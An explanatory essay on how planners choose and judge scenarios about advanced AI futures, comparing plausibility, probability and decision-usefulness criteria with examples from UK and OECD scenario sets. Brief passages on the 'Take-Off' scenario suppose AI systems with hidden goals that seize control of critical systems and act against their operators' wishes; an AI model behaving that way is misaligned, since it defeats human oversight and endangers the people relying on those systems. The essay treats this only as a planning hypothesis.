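# Plausible, probable or useful: how to choose and judge scenarios of the future with advanced AI

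## The three criteria and how they came to compete

Scenario planning is a family of methods for thinking about a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several descriptions of how things could go and work out what each would mean for a decision they face now. Armed forces, oil companies and governments have used such methods since the 1950s, and governments and think tanks have recently applied them to artificial intelligence. Practitioners have never agreed on how to choose which scenarios to include. Some want a scenario to be plausible, some want it to be probable, and others care mainly about whether it would change a decision.

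A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, usually one of a set, written to inform thinking or decisions. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's complaints about "confusion" would suggest. In their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. They included "plausible" partly because they drew mainly on the literature of intuitive logics, a workshop method associated with Shell that builds a few contrasting stories without probabilities.

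A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 AI systems will complete month-long software projects without help" is a forecast (the figure is invented), and in 2031 anyone can check whether the event occurred. A scenario is a story about a possible future, such as one in which these systems arrive in 2028, firms stop hiring junior programmers and income-tax receipts fall. Its author need not expect it to come true. This distinction is disputed. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, accepts calling scenarios forecasts if "forecast" covers any considered expectation about the future, including conditional ones.

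### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

Futurists sort ideas about the future with a few terms, which they often draw as a cone that widens with distance from the present. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines the four main terms, and each definition depends on a single verb.

| Kind of future | Definition | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | It *might* happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet | After a discovery that no one can now describe, an ordinary laptop runs an AI that outperforms every human expert |
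| Plausible | It *could* happen, on our current understanding of how the world works | AI progress stalls for some years because current training methods reach their limits |
| Probable | It is *likely to* happen, usually because current trends point that way | More organisations let AI agents work for hours without supervision |
| Preferable | It *ought to* happen, in the judgement of whoever is speaking | AI speeds up medical research and the benefits reach poor countries as well as rich ones |

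Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures can lie anywhere in the cone, since people may want something likely or something outlandish. An expert group on AI futures at the OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, started from preferences. It described desirable and undesirable futures, then looked for trajectories that would lead to the desirable ones.

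All these labels are judgements that people make in the present, and they go out of date. Voros's example is the Moon landing, which passed through most of the classes, starting with preposterous, before it became history. Ideas about AI can go through the same change in a couple of years. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites a test of PhD-level science questions on which AI systems scored barely better than chance in 2023 but beat human experts by 2025.

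"Plausible" is the hardest of the four words to define. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Nordmann places it on a ladder from the logically possible to the real. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible but breaks the laws of nature, while a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is physically possible but beyond human capability. A feasible scheme must also fit the infrastructure, money, law and social attitudes of a particular world. For Nordmann, a plausible scenario is feasible and also easy enough to imagine that "we should not be terribly surprised" if it came about. Horse-drawn buses are feasible today, since cities once ran them, but they are not plausible. People start to attach probabilities only above this rung.

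Other writers judge plausibility by evidence. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible when enough evidence supports it for people to consider it "occurrable". A scenario that is easy to imagine may not meet this test. People can easily picture an AI catastrophe familiar from films, however weak the evidence for it, and may never imagine a slowdown that is well supported. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, observes that the literature treats plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for a good scenario, yet has no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it.

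The cone does not show how useful a future is to a decision, because that depends on the choice at hand as well as on the future. A planner may get no help from a highly probable future in which every option does equally well, yet may reject the favourite option because an improbable future would ruin it.

### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn took the word "scenario" from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland retell the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had switched to "screenplay", which Rosten found undignified, and that Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling over forecasting. Kahn worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His scenarios were hypothetical sequences of events leading by different routes to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and they persuaded the Air Force that such a war could unfold and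 end in many ways. As Millett tells it, Kahn insisted that scenarios were tools for planning, not prediction, so he had no use for probabilities.

In the 1960s Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, and two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, came to ask whether the technique would work for business. Kahn had written scenarios as chains of events that started from the present, whereas Wilson and Wack described alternative states of the world at some later date, regardless of the steps that led there. In the early 1970s Wilson's team drew up four futures for the American consumer market in 1980 and assigned them probabilities based on its own judgement. Wack's team drew up two futures for international oil up to 2000 and refused to assign probabilities.

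According to Millett, Wack believed that his audience of corporate strategists had become addicted to financial and statistical forecasts and would see scenarios with numbers attached as more of the same. Napier Collyns, a veteran of the Shell team, remembered him calling mechanical extrapolation, modelling and probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

Wack's view spread. Wilson moved to the consultancy and research institute SRI International and stopped using probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who learned the method at SRI and then at Shell in London, founded the consultancy Global Business Network with colleagues in 1988. His book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) became the handbook for most practitioners. The opposing school also had roots at RAND, where two of Kahn's colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how far one development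 would raise or lower the chance of another. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, turned a version of it into software and used it in well over 100 projects for companies and governments. This school remained in the minority, and *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes intuitive logics as the standard scenario method.

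Much of this history comes from Millett, who was a party to the dispute. He joined Battelle in 1979, later managed the rewriting of its software, and learned much of the early history from Wilson and former Shell planners. His outline of who used numbers and who did not does not favor his own side, since he describes the other school as winning, but his interpretation of Wack's motives calls for more caution.

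### Three answers to one question

The plausibility school writes scenarios because the future may contain things no one has thought of. Its members argue that assigning probabilities requires a complete list of outcomes, which nobody can write for the next ten or twenty years. They argue that assigning probabilities also leads managers to focus on the most likely scenario and neglect the others, which may hold the greatest threat or opportunity. In their view, planners should check that each scenario is internally consistent and could happen, then take all of them equally seriously. Wack and Schwartz held this position, as do the teachers of the Oxford scenario planning approach, which descends from the Shell method.

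Millett and the cross-impact analysts reply that people never take all scenarios equally seriously. Executives come to favour the one that suits their hopes or their company's culture. Since they will weigh the scenarios anyway, they should state the weights, give reasons for them and revise them as new information arrives. Millett means Bayesian probabilities, which are degrees of belief that may rest on expert judgement as well as on past frequencies. On this view, a planner who tells the minister only that take-off is plausible hasn't said how worried to be, which is what the minister most needs to know.

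Decision usefulness also came out of RAND, decades after Kahn, from research on deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. In the approach the researchers developed, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails or another option would clearly do better. Those futures become the scenarios worth discussing. Robust decision making, the best-known method of this kind, favours options that do acceptably well across many futures over the option that does best in the most likely one. A scenario can be believable and fairly likely but still not help planners if it would not lead anyone to act differently.

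Each position can lead to its own mistakes. Betz, a philosopher who has catalogued the fallacies of reasoning with scenarios, describes planners who quantify uncertainties without the grounds to do so. Others treat a handful of stories as the full range of what could happen, justify a decision without considering all the relevant uncertainty, or assume that knowing something is possible is enough to decide what to do.

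Work on AI scenarios usually mixes the criteria. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, aims to be useful to decision-makers, offering policymakers five scenarios for stress-testing their policies. It also describes each scenario as plausible and places estimates of likelihood outside its scope. Its key findings nonetheless include several such estimates, expressed in words. For example, AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and the market for the most advanced models "is expected to remain highly concentrated". *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, likewise presents its scenarios both as plausible trajectories and as an aid to policymakers.

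### Attempts to settle the quarrel

One explanation for the dispute is that the parties have used words carelessly. In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, van der Helm (2006) complained that futurists used these three terms interchangeably, although language is their main tool. He argued that distinguishing them carefully would improve practitioners' writing and also give them a clearer idea of what they were working towards. A team mapping what could happen needs different evidence, and a different stopping point, from a team looking for what is likely.

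In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) criticised the practice of setting plausibility against probability. They traced the history of both words, in English generally and in scenario planning, and examined the confusions around them. Choosing one term and rejecting the other had helped to divide the field into schools and, in their judgement, had burdened it with "infertile distinctions". They proposed a richer set of combinations of the two, which would open up ways of producing scenarios that neither school had tried. The paper was conceptual, and they presented its findings as tentative propositions.

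The two proposals are compatible. A planner can keep the words apart, as van der Helm asks, and still use both in one project. Hobbs and colleagues came close to doing so. They set out four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, judged all four plausible and declined to assign probabilities. But they also asked experts what level of performance they expected, and the answers fell in the two middle scenarios. The paper therefore gives both a range of plausible outcomes and the part of it that experts expect. Millett answers the question in his title with "Yes, when", and makes the choice depend on an organisation's time, budget and culture.

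However, clearer definitions may not change how workshop participants understand the terms. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, found that participants in a simulated scenario exercise understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. If that holds generally, a facilitator who asks for plausible futures to get participants to look beyond the likely ones will often get the likely ones anyway.

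### Why transformative AI sharpens the dispute

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Claims of plausibility usually rest on precedent, since what has happened once can presumably happen again, but transformative AI has little precedent. Without it, assessing a claim about a future world means judging both what would be plausible in that world and whether that world is a plausible successor to ours. For example, the claim that governments might have only weeks to react to each advance once AI systems do most AI research requires both judgments. Nordmann calls this problem "plausibility squared" and doubts that foresight methods can settle such claims. He advises either treating the imagined world openly as a thought experiment or reducing the claim to one about trends already under way.

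Trends are a less reliable guide than one might hope. Hobbs and colleagues used the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. For software tasks, that length had been doubling about every seven months. Their evidence stops in October 2025. At the same rate, the 56 months from then to the middle of 2030 would bring eight doublings, a 256-fold increase. For the accelerating scenario, they assumed that each doubling would come 10% faster than the last. If that means each takes a tenth less time, fifteen doublings fit into the same period and the increase is about 33,000-fold. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the first year, so past data give a planner little help in working out which one the world is on.

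The pace has since changed. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks these systems can complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. The office warns that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability, and does not show that AI can work as autonomously on other tasks. Planners can still look for analogies, as Hobbs and colleagues do when they compare their accelerating scenario to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. The comparison shows that technical progress can speed up for two decades, but the price of one laboratory procedure is a poor guide to what happens when machines can do most intellectual work.

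The lack of precedent is just as much of a problem for the probability school, because its experts have no similar cases to start from. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions.

In ordinary risk analysis, a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify action. Nordmann argues that plausibility does not work like this. The idea that a particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth remains implausible, he says, however terrible the outcome would be. An AI take-off is a rapid acceleration that usually begins when AI does AI research. Planners cannot dismiss it on the same grounds, since some of the experts in the OECD exercise considered it plausible that AI would surpass human abilities by 2030. The Government Office for Science also warns of "serious, potentially even existential harms"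 if governments do not intervene. But preparing for the worst takes money, and it takes skilled people away from other work.

A hypothetical government department is responsible for responding when AI causes serious disruption. It can wait for clearer evidence, build a modest response capacity now, or launch a crash programme. Its officials do not know whether AI progress will slow, continue or take off, the three trajectories the Government Office for Science used to build its scenarios. Waiting would do little harm if progress slows but could be disastrous if it takes off. A crash programme would be largely wasted if progress slows but might be the only adequate preparation if it takes off. At the first planning meeting, one official wants to drop the take-off scenario because she cannot believe in it. A colleague wants to know how likely it is before he spends any time on it, and their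 director asks whether keeping it would change what the department does.

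## Building a set of scenarios by plausibility

In intuitive logics, a planning team turns a question about the future into four written scenarios in eight stages. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, describes a common version and illustrates it with an invented mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries. The table applies the same stages to the government department's decision.

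| Stage | What the planners do | The department's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the agenda | Choose the issue and the time horizon | How much disruption from AI must the department handle by the end of 2030? |
| 2. Find the driving forces | List everything that could affect the issue | Chip supply, automated AI research, liability law, public trust and many more |
| 3. Cluster them | Group forces that affect one another, trace each group to a single outcome, and keep the broadest and most critical groups | Chip supply, training data and automated research together determine how capable AI is in 2030 |
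| 4. Define the outcomes | Give each of these factors its two most extreme yet still plausible outcomes | AI barely improves on today's systems, or it outperforms experts at nearly everything |
| 5. Rank by uncertainty | Keep the two most uncertain factors | How capable AI is, and how widely organisations use it |
| 6. Frame the scenarios | Cross the two factors in a two-by-two grid | Four worlds, one for each combination |
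| 7. Scope them | List the main features of each world | Unemployment, cyberattacks, tax receipts |
| 8. Write the stories | Set out the key events, their order, and who does what and why | Four narratives that run from now to 2030 |

Plausibility first matters at stage 4, when planners use it to set limits that later stages build on and do not revisit. The mining company's planners decide that sales of electric cars in five years' time could be as low as 20 million or as high as 100 million, and that the Bank of England's interest rate could be anywhere between −2% and 15%. These limits have to be both extreme and plausible, but the planners have no rule for how extreme to make them. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, ask for extreme but "highly plausible" outcomes, which is a stricter test. The official who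 cannot believe in take-off could use it to remove that scenario before anyone had worked out what it would involve.

The planners judge plausibility again at stages 6 to 8, when they combine outcomes and explain how each world came about. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, give the example of an election whose winner nobody may be able to predict, though some health and tax policies follow more plausibly from one party's victory than from another's. A team can reason about its grid in the same way and drop any combination of outcomes that could not occur together.

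Wright and colleagues warn that teams reasoning forwards from known causes tend to write scenarios that are plausible but not very surprising. They describe a variant that works backwards. Planners imagine an extreme success or failure in one of the organisation's own objectives, then look for a chain of causes that could produce it. Next they ask whether the result could plausibly be more extreme still. If they think not, they write down why, so that a colleague can later check whether the reasons still hold. The department might start from a month in which it fails to respond to any serious AI incident, and work back to an attack that disables the AI system its own staff rely on.

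### From 32 worlds to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built two sets of AI scenarios with a larger version of this procedure. The original set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), combined workshops with morphological analysis, a technique for finding which values of several variables can go together. It drew on more than 70 experts and grouped 27 uncertainties into five: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each of the five became an axis with two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

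To narrow these down, the team judged whether each outcome could coexist with each outcome on the other axes. Five axes make ten pairs of axes, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so the test involves 40 judgements. If the team decides, for example, that highly capable AI cannot coexist with low use, that removes eight worlds, because the other three axes can still combine in eight ways. The team ended with a shortlist of 13, and four such exclusions can be enough to reach that number from 32. A planner who inherits such a set should therefore ask which pairs of outcomes the team ruled out, since one mistaken exclusion can remove a quarter of the possible futures.

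Experts then voted on the shortlist to choose five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", a change from the earlier test of plausibility. The chosen scenarios ranged from *AI Disappoints*, in which progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere, to *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, in which highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents.

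The team had already shaped the candidate scenarios to be useful to policymakers. It left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each world, even though it wrote that "it is implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. All five scenarios therefore contain an assumption that the team found implausible but kept because it was useful. The team also left out largely benign worlds because most of its experts thought a more positive future would require new policy, though it insisted that such a future was not implausible.

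GO-Science began by judging what was likely. It separated the critical uncertainties from "drivers of change with more certainty", such as continued improvement in the most advanced models and the continued lead of a few companies, and assumed those drivers in all five scenarios. That judgement, made without a number attached, determined which parts of the future could vary. GO-Science therefore used plausibility, probability and usefulness to build the set, although the set's first stated principle is plausibility.

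The team explained that it called the scenarios "plausible" because the experts it consulted "generally felt these scenarios could happen". This definition is honest, but it makes the result depend on which experts the team consulted and when. The team also worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it acknowledged that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives.

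The June 2026 update uses six uncertainties, because the office separated the effect of AI on jobs from the extent of its use. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Combining only the two extremes of each would give 64 scenarios, and combining all the scores would give 15,625. The office again chose five scenarios, which it describes as plausible and "stretching", and it declined to estimate their likelihood.

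| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In the fifth world, Take-Off, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and some have hidden goals and control over critical systems. The scores show that the same technical progress can lead to very different problems. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. Augmented Growth, the only world with entirely new themes, was added by the office to balance risks and opportunities, after it had deliberately excluded favourable worlds the first time. The set can change in this way without experts changing their minds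 about what could happen.

None of these worlds combines highly capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better systems will attract more users, but it concedes that law, culture or limited access could keep adoption low. This missing world matters to the department because officials who had chosen to wait would see little disruption for several years and might think they had chosen well, while the potential for sudden disruption grew. The department can add this world, since the office encourages policy teams to develop more specific scenarios from the common set.

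### Testing the lowest bound

Scores of 1 and 5 mark the limits of what the office considered plausible for 2030. At a capability score of 1, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" or learn continuously once in use. Even a score of 1 implies systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026.

Five months later this lower limit looked out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how he worked with Anthropic's model Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.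 In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

In mathematics, at least, AI had passed the scale's lowest level with more than three years to go until 2030. Someone defending the scale could point to the word "autonomously", because a human expert took part in finding the proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as having found it "working with Claude". But the office's slow worlds also have AI in 2030 that is "limited at producing novel insights", and mathematics joins the fields in which AI far outperforms experts only at a score of 3. Mathematics is still an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs trials in patients.

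The original set had a similar problem. Its lower limit for 2030 was AI restricted to "call and response" under human oversight, with gradual improvement in specific tasks. By June 2026 the office was already describing agents that carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention. In both sets the experts placed the lower limit too close to the systems they knew, and AI passed it within a few months or years.

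A slowdown is still plausible, but if progress stalled in 2027, it would stall at a higher level than the slow scenarios assume. Planners should assess AI's current level separately from its rate of improvement, and restart the slow scenario from the current level whenever they revise the set. For the department, the revision weakens the case for waiting, because even if AI never improved again, organisations would still spend years finding uses for systems that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

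A single capability score also hides how uneven AI is. In mathematics, AI at the end of 2026 had some of the abilities that the office places at 3 or above, but a planner could reasonably score it lower on long, open-ended office work. The department could separately score the abilities that affect its own work, such as finding security flaws or impersonating officials. It could also note beside each limit what observation would disprove it. For example, "No major theorem proved with AI before 2030" would have been a clear entry for the bottom of the scale, and it would have been disproved in November.

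### Why leave out the numbers

One reason some planners prefer plausibility, despite its vagueness, is that a group can often agree on what is plausible when it can't agree on a probability. Wright and colleagues describe plausibility in intuitive logics as "a socially-negotiated framing of what is seen as broadly reasonable". Suppose one official in the department gives take-off by 2030 a 2% chance and a colleague gives it 30%. If both accept that take-off could happen, they can start working out what it would require of the department without first settling the figure.

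When people agree that a scenario is "plausible", one may put its probability at 2% and another at 30%, which may justify very different budgets. Their agreement may also reflect rank more than argument. Wright and colleagues note that the basic method does not offset differences in power, so junior staff may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. They recommend that a different subgroup attack each completed scenario. In an experiment they cite, groups with an assigned devil's advocate, or with two sides arguing opposed proposals, rated their decisions and their questioning of assumptions more highly than groups that only sought consensus did. These self-ratings are better evidence of how the discussion felt than of whether the decisions were good.

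The Oxford approach instead uses scenarios to help managers see the present differently, which a scenario can do without coming true. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) distinguish an organisation's immediate environment, such as its suppliers, customers and competitors, from the wider forces it cannot influence. Scenarios explore how those forces could transform the immediate environment. They argue that nobody can assign precise probabilities to these changes in turbulent conditions, so the group should look for scenarios that it finds plausible, challenging and useful.

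The article's main case is Rolls-Royce, the aircraft engine maker, which issued five profit warnings in 2014 and 2015. About 25 of its managers researched topics such as counterfeit parts and migration, then met for three days in early 2016 to write scenarios for 2040. The company narrowed twelve scenarios to three. Anyone who proposed an investment that year had to explain how each scenario would affect it, and management rejected proposals that did not. The case shows that scenarios without probabilities can change how a large company makes decisions, but not that the decisions improved. People who ran the exercise and a former Rolls-Royce director also helped write the article.

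Ramírez and colleagues also define a plausible scenario in a way that undermines the separation they want between plausibility and probability. They write that it should be "neither too improbable nor too familiar". Ruling out scenarios that are too familiar is a sensible guard against dull ones. But nobody can tell that a scenario is too improbable without a rough idea of how probable it is, so the Oxford planners still use a probability threshold but don't say where it lies.

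### Grading surprise instead of sharing out belief

The strongest theoretical argument for plausibility concerns futures that nobody has thought of yet. The economist G. L. S. Shackle worked it out in the 1940s and 1950s, and later wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* has revived the theory for planners.

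Shackle distinguished repeatable decisions from those he called crucial. Someone who tosses a coin a thousand times learns a frequency that will help with the next thousand tosses. A crucial decision cannot be repeated, because it changes the circumstances in which it was made. Shell's cut in refining capacity before the 1970s oil crisis was crucial in this sense, and so is a government's crash programme on AI, which would alter what companies, rival states and skilled workers do next.

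The subjective probabilities Millett favours need no such long run, but another of Shackle's objections applies to them too. Probabilities must add up to 1, so they require a complete list of outcomes. Suppose the department gives a 30% chance to a slowdown, 50% to continued progress and 20% to take-off. Then someone suggests that governments might agree to halt the training of more powerful systems, and the group gives this a 10% chance. The other three must shrink, in proportion, to 27%, 45% and 18%. Shackle saw no reason why thinking of a new possibility should make the old ones less believable.

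He proposed that people grade their disbelief in each outcome by asking how surprised they would be if it happened, given how they see the world now. The grades run from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. They need not add up to a fixed total. The department might give continued progress 0 out of 10, a slowdown 2 and take-off 5, then add a halt at 4 without changing the other grades.

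The probability school can fairly reply that the group could have reserved 10% for "something else" from the start and taken the halt's probability from that reserve, leaving the other numbers unchanged. Shackle considered such a reserve no more than an admission that the list was incomplete. He had a point, since nobody can estimate the probability of a category whose contents are unknown. But admitting ignorance openly is better than leaving it out, and a planner who discovers a serious new possibility often should become less confident in the old ones. The objection shows that probabilities over an open future are partly arbitrary, but not that they are useless.

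To choose between options, Shackle proposed that the decision-maker find the gain and the loss from each that most command attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. The table uses invented scores for the department. It combines size and surprise by multiplying each score by 1 for continued progress, 0.8 for a slowdown and 0.5 for take-off, a simple rule chosen for this example.

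| Option | Slowdown | Continued progress | Take-off | Most striking gain after discount | Most striking loss after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | +10 | −30 | −100 | 8 | 50 |
| Modest capacity | −5 | +20 | −40 | 20 | 20 |
| Crash programme | −40 | −15 | +60 | 30 | 32 |

Waiting offers a striking gain of 8 against a striking loss of 50, and both other options look better. The choice between those two depends on how the director weighs losses against gains. The example also shows two weaknesses in the method. First, waiting would lose 30 if progress continued, which would surprise nobody, but this loss is ignored because only the most striking one counts. Second, the multiplication treats surprise grades as real measurements, when an official who writes down "5" may mean only "more than 2". Anyone who objects to invented probabilities should be just as wary of invented surprise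 grades.

### Choosing the axes by what nobody knows

In Stage 5 of intuitive logics, planners identify the most uncertain factors, but the method doesn't define "uncertain". In 2023, Derbyshire and colleagues proposed a definition based on what John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). Weight depends on how complete the evidence about a claim is, while probability depends on how far that evidence favours the claim.

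An example about tennis shows how the same probability can rest on different evidence. Miss Julie knows both players in one match very well and expects a close contest. She knows nothing about the players in a second match. In a third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She may give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people in her position would bet only on the first.

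Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that planners assess, for each factor, what they know conclusively, what they know incompletely, and how much room there is for causes nobody has imagined. The planners then use the two factors with the least complete evidence as the scenario axes. For the department, the evidence on the size of the working-age population in 2030 is largely complete, since almost everyone who will belong to it is already alive. The evidence on AI capability in 2030 is much less complete, despite years of test results, because nobody knows how chip supply, training data and automated research will combine. The department therefore assumes the same population in every scenario and uses AI capability as an axis.

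Building the scenarios around the least understood factors, those with low weight, counters a habit that Keynes described. He thought it reasonable for people to rely on facts they felt confident about, but he saw that this leads them to project the present into the future. New evidence can reduce weight if it reveals gaps that nobody had noticed. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, planners knew more about what AI could do in mathematics, but they also had a new question about how far the same methods would work in other sciences.

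The proposal improves only one stage of the procedure. Weight determines which factors should vary, but a team still has to decide how far each one could plausibly vary. The ranking also still depends on judgement, especially when estimating how much nobody has imagined.

### Making plausibility checkable

If plausibility means what experts generally feel could happen, an outsider cannot check it. Wiek and colleagues proposed in 2013 a standard of sufficient evidence, and an outsider can examine that evidence. A planner can apply the standard to each part of a scenario instead of to the whole. The department might divide take-off into four claims: AI systems do most AI research, this makes progress much faster, competition leads developers to neglect safety, and the resulting systems act against their operators' wishes. Officials would then list the evidence for each claim and identify which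 claim has the weakest evidence.

The standard cannot determine how much evidence is enough. It also favours developments that have already left evidence, which is awkward for a technology with few precedents. But it gives people who disagree something specific to discuss.

A computer can now check other parts of the judgement. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, define plausibility and the other usual criteria as formal rules and generate every kind of outcome that the rules allow. An analyst first writes down the actors, what each of them wants, which actions are possible and what each action changes. The program then searches for sequences of events up to a set length. It accepts a sequence as a scenario only if it meets these conditions:

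- **Plausible:** Each actor's action serves that actor's aims, answers another actor's move or prepares for one of these. Events form a connected story that does not go round in circles, and any event that nobody chose must lead to a later action.
- **Internally consistent:** No step breaks a rule that the analyst has laid down for the subject.
- **Relevant:** Something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it began.
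- **Challenging:** The outcome differs from the one the organisation expects.

The program keeps one scenario for each distinct outcome, so that the set is diverse. In a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, the analyst specifies that an oil embargo requires a united cartel of producers. In one scenario, a war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. This scenario passes because the embargo serves the cartel's aims and cuts the importer's capacity to buy oil, which is Shell's concern. If the cartel then splits while the embargo remains in force, the scenario breaks the consistency rule. If the scenario ends before the embargo, it fails on relevance, even though a war has begun.

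If a scenario can have at most three events, the program finds two: the embargo, and a future in which the cartel splits, peace holds and the economy grows. A war with a divided cartel needs four events, so the program omits it unless the analyst raises the limit. The limit therefore excludes futures just as a plausibility judgement would, and a planner should try several limits.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also tested the program on real conflicts. They gave it the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. The resulting scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include those three about once in 45 attempts. But knowing which countries were already hostile makes the wars easier to guess than that, and the researchers designed the model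 after the wars had happened. In a test on shipping, the program found both the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

The formal conditions make a planner's reasoning visible, but they don't test whether its premises are true. If the analyst forgets to specify that the cartel wants an embargo, the program rejects the embargo story as implausible. A model of take-off would have the same limitation. The analyst would have to decide in advance whether automated research produces rapid progress, and the program would accept or reject the scenario on that basis. The Government Office for Science assumes no take-off in its two middle worlds, where AI automates much of AI research but returns diminish because computing power and good data run short.

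The official who cannot believe in take-off can use this to state her objection more precisely. She may accept that AI will do most AI research and that competition will weaken safety, but still doubt that the research will speed up enough. Her colleagues can then ask what evidence would change her mind. If AI takes over more of the research each year, she has to give up her doubt if progress accelerates, and has more reason for it if progress does not.

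## Checking whether a plausibility judgement only tracks familiarity

Planners who choose scenarios by plausibility want to include futures that a forecaster would leave out as unlikely. Critics think the criterion often excludes such futures. People tend to call a future plausible when it resembles what they have already seen, so a team that screens its scenarios for plausibility may throw out the sudden breaks with the past that it set out to find. For example, the official who cannot believe in take-off may doubt it only because nothing like it has happened in her lifetime.

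Derbyshire and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and tested it with an experiment. In their account, an event surprises people when it falls outside the range they expected, which they base on past experience and present knowledge. They judge plausibility against the same experience, which makes surprise "the near inverse of plausibility". Planners who ask a group only for plausible outcomes therefore keep it within the range it already expects, which excludes the events that would surprise it. This criticism comes from within the plausibility school, since Derbyshire had earlier used Shackle's theory to defend plausibility.

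### What makes a story seem to fit

*A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) describes plausibility judgement as a two-step process. People picture the events, using what they already know to fill in the links between them, and then assess how well the picture fits that knowledge. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" fits easily because people know that sharp objects burst balloons. If the balloon melts instead, the reader has to suppose that the pin was extremely hot, and the story seems less plausible.

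In this model, a story gains plausibility when several separate pieces of knowledge support its links. It loses plausibility when the explanation is long or convoluted, or depends on something hypothetical, like the hot pin. Strong support can make a complicated story plausible, but conjecture makes even a simple, well-supported one seem less plausible. Connell and Keane turned the model into a program that reads a pair of sentences and rates their plausibility from 0 to 10. Its ratings were close to those people gave.

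Take-off does badly on every criterion because few past events support it, the explanation has many steps, and it depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet. A slowdown does well because most people have watched some technology mature. The department can't infer from either result how AI will develop. The model also comes mostly from research on pairs of sentences about simple events, such as a bottle falling off a shelf and smashing, and a judgement about the world in 2030 may involve much more.

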